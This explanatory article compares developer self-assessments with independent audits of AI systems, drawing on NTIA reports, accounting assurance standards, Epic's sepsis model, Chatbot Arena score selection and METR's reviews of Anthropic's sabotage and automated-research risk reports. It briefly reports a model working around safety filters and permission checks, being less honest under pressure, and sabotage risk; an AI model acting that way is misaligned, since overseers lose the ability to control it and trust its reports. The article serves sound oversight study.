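# Self-assessed and independent evaluations of AI systems: what each can show

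## Who evaluates an AI system, and what it is judged against

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, that ends in a finding. Some evaluations take an afternoon, in which a developer runs its model on a few thousand test questions and counts the right answers. Others take months, with outside specialists who interview staff and have access to internal records. Companies publish some or all of the results to support their claims about their products. People who cannot run the tests themselves use those results to decide whether to buy, permit or insure a system.

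How much a reader can learn from an evaluation depends heavily on who carried it out and whether they judged the system against the company's own claims or against outside criteria. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, states the distinction between claims and outside criteria clearly in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). The report draws on more than 1,400 comments that the NTIA received after asking the public in April 2023 how to hold AI companies to account. It dates from the Biden administration. Werner (2024) added a note to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* in March 2026 that the Trump administration has since taken AI policy in a different direction, but this does not affect the distinction.

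### Evaluation, assurance and audit

People in the field use "evaluation" and "assurance" loosely, but the terms differ. Evaluation is the broader term and covers any examination of the kind just described, whoever does it. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated conclusion about a system is right, given to people who cannot check it for themselves. A good evaluation can produce it. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) took the phrase "justified confidence" from software engineering. A persuasive brochure does not provide assurance if it creates confidence without justifying it. Neither does a careful test that a developer keeps to itself, because even if the test justifies confidence, nobody outside the company gets any.

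An audit is a formal evaluation by a party independent of the company, with stated criteria, scope and conclusion. NTIA concedes that companies can "audit" their own systems in ordinary speech, but it reserves the word for independent work. Not everyone does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits for the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, also defines related terms differently. It uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or its maker, and "assessment" for either or both. NTIA uses "evaluation" more broadly, which is more convenient because it leaves open what the evaluator compared the system with.

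People who rely on evaluations of AI systems want to learn different things from them. A business or government agency that buys a system wants to know whether it will do the job, but few buyers have the staff to find out. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared outside audit would save each buyer from attempting its own. Insurers need data on how often systems fail and how badly, and without it some have excluded AI harms from their policies altogether. Regulators want to know whether a company has followed the rules, and investors want to know what liabilities they are taking on. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) adds workers and the general public, who often have no contract with anyone involved and whose interests can differ from the customer's. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policing software, whose makers naturally focus on the police who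 use it, although local residents may have quite different expectations of it. An evaluation that satisfies the police may therefore not test what matters to residents.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors in many industries classify evaluations by the evaluator's relation to the company. In the convention Raji and colleagues describe, a company performs a first-party audit on its own products. A second-party audit is performed by someone on the other side of a contract, usually a customer or a firm the customer hires, and usually to check whether the supplier has met the contract's terms. For example, a city is a second party if it buys facial recognition software and has a laboratory test it for bias before paying. A third-party audit is performed by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do it.

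Who evaluates an AI system matters because evaluators differ in access and incentive. A company knows its own system best and can examine parts of it that no outsider sees, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) treats first-party evaluation, usually called self-assessment, as valuable but unlikely to be enough, since organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

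Sources disagree on what separates a second-party audit from a third-party one. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, defines second-party audits as those done by the developer's contractors, including the large consulting companies, and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. NTIA also uses the phrase "contracted second party". In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues call this a third-party audit, but under the European paper's definition it is a second-party one. Journalists and academics who test a product without its maker's cooperation are third parties under that definition, and the paper explicitly includes independent researchers. Raji and colleagues observe that such work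 is not conventionally treated as auditing, however much it has uncovered.

Neither usage is wrong, but readers learn very little from the label "third-party" unless they also know who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who controlled publication. Raji and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, citing the hiring-software company HireVue, which had the consultancy ORCAA audit its product. Conflicting accounts of that audit followed, which Raji and colleagues take as evidence that a company can distort even a hired consultant's work when it manages the publication. The simplest safe usage is to call anyone separate from the company an outside evaluator and then state the terms of the evaluation.

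### Claims and independent criteria

Evaluations also differ in what they judge a system against. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) describes two kinds. A claims evaluation addresses the question "Is the AI system performing as claimed with the stated limitations?" The other kind examines the system against "criteria independent of an AI actor's claims", where an AI actor is a company that develops or deploys the system. Those criteria may come from a statute, a technical standard, or the evaluator's own analysis of what could go wrong. They may be narrow, such as accuracy at one task, or much broader.

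NTIA sees practical merit in checking claims because a claim tends to allow a yes-or-no finding, and consumer protection law already lets US authorities act against companies that make false ones. The security company Trail of Bits went further, telling the agency that audits should test performance against verifiable claims rather than accepted benchmarks.

The drawback of evaluating only a company's claims is that the company decides what gets checked. If it never says anything about how its product treats older applicants, the evaluation has nothing to check on that subject, and the omission will not count as a failure. NTIA's list of questions an audit should ask begins with whether the system suits its purpose and whether its processes, controls and performance are as claimed. An audit that only validates claims stops after that first item. It leaves out the rest, including whether an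 independent evaluator would judge that the company has reduced the risks far enough, whether the training data were adequate, and whether anyone consulted the workers and consumers whom the system affects.

### Four evaluations of one hiring tool

Who evaluates an AI system and where the criteria come from can vary independently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends some applicants for interview. The company advertises that the software agrees with experienced recruiters on at least nine applications in ten. The law where it operates requires any such tool to recommend women at a rate at least 80 per cent of that for men. The company and an outside evaluator each test the software against both criteria, using 1,000 applications, half of them from women.

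| | Company's claim: at least 90% agreement with recruiters | Legal rule: women's rate at least 80% of men's |
|---|---|---|
| **The company tests** | 93% agreement. Claim holds. | Recommends 200 men and 165 women. Ratio 0.83. Passes. |
| **An outsider tests** | 90.5% agreement. Claim holds. | Recommends 200 men and 140 women. Ratio 0.70. Fails. |

When the company tests its own claim, it learns that the sales department did not make the number up. But a customer has to trust that the company chose the applications and recruiters fairly, and that it did not run the test several times and report only the best run.

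When the company tests itself against the legal rule, it cannot replace the ratio with a statistic it likes better, but it can still choose the sample. In this example, it used applications to a single client that happened to attract unusually well-qualified women. Nobody lied, and the ratio of 0.83 is correct for those applications, but it is a poor guide to the rest.

The outside evaluator gathers applications from many employers and brings in recruiters with no tie to the company. Agreement is a little lower, at 90.5 per cent, but still supports the claim. This is a real achievement, and the company can now truthfully say that an independent evaluator has confirmed its accuracy figure. But the product breaks the law. The evaluator's report may be competent and honest throughout and still leave this out, because nobody asked the evaluator to check.

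The problem appears only when the outsider applies the legal rule. The two outside results are consistent, because if the recruiters favour men, software that copies them faithfully will agree with them nine times in ten and reproduce their preference. Passing the legal rule would not have shown that the tool picks people who can do the work, since the rule concerns only disparity between groups. A program that recommended applicants by tossing a coin would treat men and women nearly alike, but it would be useless to the employer.

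An evaluator can do both jobs in one engagement. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) joins them with "and/or". Brundage and colleagues define an audit as including both, so the auditor verifies what the developer says about safety and security and also judges its systems and practices against relevant standards.

### Two meanings of "independent"

The example also shows that the word "independent" is ambiguous. It can describe an evaluator who has no stake in the result, or criteria that the company did not write. NTIA uses it both ways in one report. Its "independent evaluations" are done by outsiders, while anyone, including the company's own staff, can use its "criteria independent of an AI actor's claims." In the table, the outsider's check of the accuracy claim has only an independent evaluator, and the company's test against the law has only independent criteria.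 A company could truthfully describe either one as an independent evaluation in a press release.

When a company uses another organization's method, readers can more easily confuse who designed the test with who ran it. Raji and colleagues report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI described itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a methodology of the American Civil Liberties Union, a prominent critic of the technology. The reference to the ACLU identifies the source of the method but not who ran the test. The claim also draws attention to accuracy, although much of the legal action against Clearview concerned where the company got its pictures of people's faces.

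### Assertion and opinion in accounting

Accountants have dealt with the same problem for much longer, and NTIA calls their system the obvious point of comparison. In a financial audit, according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), management certifies statements about the company's finances and internal controls. An independent professional reviews those statements against standards set by a separate body and gives an opinion on them. Investors are the intended readers.

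This arrangement is both a claims evaluation and a criteria-based evaluation, because the company claims to have met somebody else's standard. The accounting firm PwC proposed to NTIA that AI evaluations should work the same way, with management asserting that it complies with a recognised framework for trustworthy AI and an outside firm providing assurance on that assertion. A manager at the company that makes the hiring tool would have to sign a declaration that the product meets the 80 per cent rule, and the auditor would then check whether the declaration was true.

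*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the profession's general rules for opinions on matters other than past financial results. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures the subject against the criteria, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information is free of material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. In either case, the practitioner must first decide whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended readers. If they are not, and the client will not change them, the practitioner must normally decline to treat the job as an assurance engagement. A bare statement that a hiring tool is "fair" would probably fail this test because it names no measure of fairness, and many claims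 that AI companies make about their products have the same flaw.

IAASB also requires the practitioner to state one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states positively that the company's declaration is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and may examine fewer items, relying more on asking staff and less on testing the company's controls. The conclusion is then worded negatively, stating that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the declaration is materially wrong. The report must tell readers that this level is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

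A hurried reader can easily miss the difference between "it is correct" and "we noticed nothing wrong", and the second statement may be true mainly because the practitioner did not look very hard. "Limited" describes the depth of the work, not the breadth of the subject. An auditor could give reasonable assurance about one ratio for one version of the hiring tool, or limited assurance about everything its maker does.

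Some researchers have started to apply these ideas to AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) takes the template for its assurance report from business accounting. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels and call the lowest "limited assurance". They acknowledge that audits at the two lowest levels may catch a company's honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

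The standards and oversight behind a financial auditor's opinion do not carry over to AI as readily. American financial auditors work with accounting standards that the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors. Many of the properties that people want from AI systems have no settled standards. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* reports that the people and organisations who wrote to the agency disagreed about whether independent audits are possible before there are agreed criteria.

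## Self-assessment by developers and deployers

Companies do most of the testing of AI systems themselves. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones. Even developers that invite outside evaluators usually do most of the work. Anthropic ran most evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. They are the same language model, one with stricter safeguards than the other. A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. This card and an earlier one from Anthropic describe the evaluation process in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

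### From choosing the risks to publishing the results

The company first decides which risks to look for. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes several ways serious harm could come about and sets a threshold for each. The CB-1 threshold concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns whether it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one.

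Staff then design tests and decide what result would worry them. For CB-1, Anthropic combined trials by human experts with three automated tests. On two long virology tasks, it treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, the threshold is the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Even a "low concern" result required meeting every criterion for all ten pathogens, and the model did so for one.

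Much of this testing takes place before the model is finished. Anthropic tests several snapshots saved during training. These include a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, which is tested because a model that refuses to answer will look less capable than it is. Some published scores therefore come from a slightly different model than the one customers get.

The findings then go through internal review. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders. The group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior management can approve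 or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

A developer can also respond to its own assessment by limiting who gets access to a model. In early 2026 Anthropic was worried enough about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to hold a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Further testing showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic then withheld it from general release and gave a few partners access for defensive security work, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require these limits.

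Finally, the company publishes the material. Anthropic splits it between system cards, which each cover one new model, and periodic risk reports, which cover all its models and the measures meant to keep them safe.

### The case for looking inward

Some evidence exists only inside the company. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 in their own work, internal monitoring detected it working around safety filters or faulty permission checks. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored, so an outsider with a few weeks' access would probably never have seen one. Developers can also test snapshots of a model during training, when they can still fix a fault by retraining the model or adding a safeguard. An outside evaluator who receives the finished product shortly before launch can do little more than report the fault.

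Keeping the results private may also make self-assessments more thorough. If a company must publish everything it finds, its managers have a reason to search less, because further searching may turn up something embarrassing. BSA, a trade association for software companies, told NTIA that compulsory publication would "result in less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues". An insurers' association made a similar point. NTIA accepted that pressure to allow outside scrutiny may make self-examination less rigorous.

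The incentive is plausible, but the people describing it represent companies that would have to publish, and they gave NTIA a prediction rather than measurements. Private results give outsiders no assurance, and even a candid report may change little inside the company. NTIA observes that the effect of an internal evaluation depends on how staff communicate it and how much management cares. As a compromise, the research group ARC proposed that companies testing themselves for dangerous capabilities should state publicly what they test for, how they test and what they would do if they found such a capability. Outsiders could then notice a missing test even without seeing every result.

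### The case against

The engineering association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". A company that stands to earn money from a release also chooses which risks to test for, writes the tests, sets the pass marks and interprets the scores. It can favour itself at any of these steps without stating anything false.

The meaning of one Mythos 5.1 result depended heavily on Anthropic's interpretation. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed to have become too easy and measured persuasion of simulated people. These reasons are reasonable, but Anthropic both set the threshold and decided that reaching it was inconclusive. Anthropic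 was also sceptical of the more reassuring DNA result. It doubts that the DNA test tracks whether a design would work biologically, and plans to drop it.

Revising a test can also change a comparison. Anthropic updated the virology questions with images, which reversed the order of two older models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and they probably aren't, but a less scrupulous company could advertise whichever result it preferred.

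The scope for judgement grows as models improve. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the objectively scored tests that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them, so it relied more on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. Anthropic also acknowledged that, late in the process, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Such disclosures are some evidence of good faith, but readers still cannot tell what a company left out. Finding out how inaccurate self-assessments are requires comparing them with results from outside the company.

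### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random scoring would get 0.5.

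*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's evaluation could therefore credit the model with detecting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and disregarded alerts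 that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital that wants early warnings.

Besides the 0.63 result, other outside validations of the model found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022, Epic released a redesigned version that hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

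| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by others |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021; 0.65–0.84 across the four systems |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 across the four systems |

This time the researchers' results agreed with Epic's figure, but the agreement depends partly on both having excluded the same scores. The researchers followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available, which removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

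Even when a developer reports a good average result, each hospital also has to choose its own settings and check how the model performs there. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 in the Emory system in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Even at the right settings, between 74 and 87 per cent of alerts were false. The researchers advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients before relying on it. Hospitals commonly skip this form of deployer self-assessment. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

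### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Epic and its critics counted different things when they evaluated the sepsis model. A company can also mislead readers with a measurement that everyone accepts, by taking it many times and publishing only one of the results.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the organisers let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants this way before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

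Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result because every score contains some luck. If a company enters identical copies of one model, each copy's score is its true strength plus a random error. The errors average zero, but the top-scoring copy has the largest error, which is positive on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a typical margin of error of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

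Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so it is unclear how much of the second gap was a real difference in quality. Simulations also showed an advantage, but the paper gives inconsistent estimates of its size, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 for twenty in another. Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how much Meta gained, because the researchers never saw its private scores.

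A company can do all of this without falsifying anything. Developers often finish with several candidates and have to choose one. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to test unreleased models anonymously, and the organisers allowed it. Readers drew the wrong conclusion because they saw a single score and could not know how many attempts the company had made. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of private variants, perhaps three at a time.

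Frequent entrants also collect more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

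### Impacts that companies leave out

Companies can also avoid a bad result by not reporting on a subject. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They graded each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation).

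Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64, partly because of how they were collected. The researchers searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so they would not have found studies that ignored it, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it omitted. The grades also measure how detailed a report is rather than how good the evaluation was, so a company could score 3 for a bad test that it described thoroughly.

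Meta reported in detail on bias in its earlier models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had measured both bias and environmental impact before, so they could hardly claim that no method existed. Bias reporting rose again in the third quarter of 2025, but only 11 models came out in that quarter.

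Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from model developers. One, at a for-profit company, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Such omissions are deliberate, though they need not involve false statements. Interviewees also described practical obstacles to reporting, including a shortage of research staff and a lack of reliable methods. They said that some suppliers of computing power would not disclose where their data centres were, which makes environmental impact difficult to work out.

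Outsiders cannot always find out what developers leave out of their reports. They can test a public model for bias, but they cannot work out from its answers how many people labelled the training data or what the company paid them. Only 8 per cent of the developers' reports mentioned this labour, and there were almost no outside studies of it.

### Internal audit

A company can reduce the conflict of interest without letting outsiders in by changing whom its evaluators answer to. Banks and listed companies already have internal auditors, who are employees or contractors that examine the company's controls and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI developers could do the same.

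A chief audit executive would draw up a plan for the board to approve, and the auditors would have access to whatever they needed. They would work separately from the product and safety teams, and their rewards would not depend on a launch. A product manager under pressure to meet a release date could then neither choose the auditors' questions nor suppress their findings. The auditors could check whether the safety tests reflect how a model behaves and whether anyone had released a model without the required approvals. In OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, company leaders advise other company leaders on the release itself.

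The arrangement has weak points. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a company may recruit auditors from its own technical teams, who then check controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for such staff. Auditors can also mistake good paperwork for good practice. Equifax, the American credit agency, had written procedures for managing security risks before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known software flaws unpatched. And a yearly audit goes out of date quickly when developers release major models about every 110 days.

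Some of the conflict of interest would remain even if the internal audit were perfect. The board shares the company's interest in selling its products, and the public may never see what the auditors tell the board. Gomez and colleagues suggest bringing outside specialists into the most important audits, under the direction of the head of internal audit. At Anthropic, the trustees of a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, help select the board. Since April 2026, the company has also allowed the trust to request an external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company picks.

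## Checking a company's own claims

In a risk report, a company writes down what it believes about its system and why, which gives an outside reviewer a starting point. A claims evaluation checks whether those statements are true and whether the company had good grounds for making them.

### From statement to verdict

The evaluator first picks out the claims in what the company has published. A long document can contain hundreds, so the evaluator has to decide which ones the rest depend on. Each of those has to be precise enough that it could turn out to be false. The imaginary hiring company claimed that its software agrees with experienced recruiters on at least nine applications in ten. For a job where recruiters turn down 90 per cent of applicants, a program that rejected everybody would also meet that standard. An evaluator might therefore check separately how often the tool recommends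 the applicants recruiters chose and how often it rejects the ones they turned down.

Next, the evaluator lists the evidence the company offers for each claim. Often, several claims rest on a single test and some have no evidence.

The evaluator then checks the evidence and the reasoning separately. Checking the evidence means asking whether the company measured what it meant to measure and counted correctly. To check the reasoning, the evaluator assumes every figure is right and asks whether the conclusion follows. If every application in the hiring company's sample was for a sales job, its figure could be flawless and still reveal little about how the tool treats nurses. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an online essay, makes this kind of complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies publish their models' results on tests of dangerous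 capabilities, where the models often seem to do well, but usually don't explain why such results indicate safety.

If the evidence has gaps, the evaluator asks for more, such as raw data, internal documents or interviews with the people who did the work. Outsiders without that access depend on what the company publishes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, gives outside scrutiny of the methods as one reason to publish safety tests.

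Finally, the evaluator gives a verdict on each claim, because a single grade for the whole document would make weak claims hard to see among strong ones.

### Confirming an assessment or testing its conclusion

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable general-purpose models, sets out AI developers' terms for this work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In "confirmation", an outsider examines how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions are well supported. In "robustness" work, the outsider tests the developer's safety conclusions by other methods, which the outsider usually chooses. In "supplementation", outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra staff. For example, a biologist might help a company design a test, which is useful but does not check any of the company's claims.

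An outsider can check an assessment by replication, which means rerunning the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. Few outsiders have the resources to repeat everything, so they usually focus on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. Replication can uncover programming errors or show that a score depends heavily on the prompt's wording. But it requires nearly the same version of the model and exact records of the original test, which outsiders often struggle to get.

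In a methodology review, the reviewer checks whether a test measures the right thing but doesn't rerun it. For example, the reviewer might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This can reveal that a test is badly designed, but not that someone made a mistake while running it.

In a holistic review, the reviewer examines the whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that reviewers commonly find in such arguments: companies treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, dismiss results that don't fit, or rely on unvalidated assumptions. But the reviewer works from documents that describe how the company intended its safeguards to work, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

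Confirmation stays within the developer's own framework, so it may miss a danger the developer never considered. Robustness work is more likely to find it. The outsider may bring its own tests or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. Agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence than the same result from one method used twice. But the quality of outsiders' methods varies, and a failed attack may only mean that the attackers ran out of time or ideas.

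Reviewing a company's argument for a claim and testing the claim independently can also give different answers. A reviewer may find the argument sound within its scope, but an outsider's test may then show that the conclusion is wrong. An argument may also be flawed even though its conclusion is right, as happened when outsiders reviewed Anthropic's case that its models could not automate research.

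### How METR grades claims

METR is a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do without human help. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), it tried out a method for grading a company's claims. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

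METR judged each major claim in three ways:

- Adequacy of information: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic about as confident as it should be?
- Agreement: does METR think that strong evidence supports the claim, whether that evidence comes from Anthropic or from somewhere else?

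Because METR can draw on outside evidence for the last of these, it can agree with a claim that the company argued for badly.

METR also classified its objections as minor, significant or critical. An objection is critical only if it is likely to affect the report's main conclusion. Anthropic had claimed, for example, that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks if someone ran it 1,000 times on each one and combined the answers by vote. It called this a minor issue, partly because the method would be expensive and partly because such tasks are far easier than sabotage. Anthropic had also treated the model's weakness against planted instructions as a sign of limited ability. METR did not dispute the weakness but considered it barely any evidence about ability,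 since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. It requested that Anthropic's employees be able to read the answers. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen them, so it could compare the accounts. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

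Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its visible reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no way to check some other answers directly, including estimates of how much more computing power had gone into one model than another, so a review of this kind works only if the company answers in good faith.

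An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues were removed, many because Anthropic had changed its report. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion and found the evidence rigorous enough to support it.

These corrections improved Anthropic's report, but a reader who sees only the final documents may think too highly of the company's first attempt. METR has since started publishing two versions of its reviews, one of the report as METR received it and one that allows for the changes the company plans to make. METR (2026) did this in March for a later report on sabotage and in May for one on automated research.

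### A survey of 16 employees

The May review examined one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. Anthropic was concerned that AI models might one day carry out research and development (R&D) by themselves. Technical progress could then become so fast that it upset the balance of power between countries, and models with dangerous goals could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "very low".

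Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate AI R&D. It used AI research as an early indicator for other important fields because it understood that field best. It therefore considered the risk low in all of these fields.

Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave this argument much support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it was the equal of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff.

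Participants in the survey judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, if Anthropic improved the tools and software around it. Anthropic summarised the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

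METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looks much more closely at the survey, because Anthropic gave METR the list of questions. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at one in a thousand had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen it straight away, the survey would have shown only that they all put the chance below 50 per cent, which falls far short of showing that the risk is very low.

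Five of the 16 first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of these exchanges but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure, and it rated the problem as minor. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if anyone had misread the question and given an answer that implied too little risk, the mistake would have stayed in the results.

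One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be right, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate and proposed saying instead that 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

METR found smaller problems with the wording. The survey asked what would happen with "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left out that word in its report, which slightly overstated what its staff had ruled out. One table in the survey was about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low estimate. METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, because people in its own controlled trials had found it hard to estimate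 how AI affected their work.

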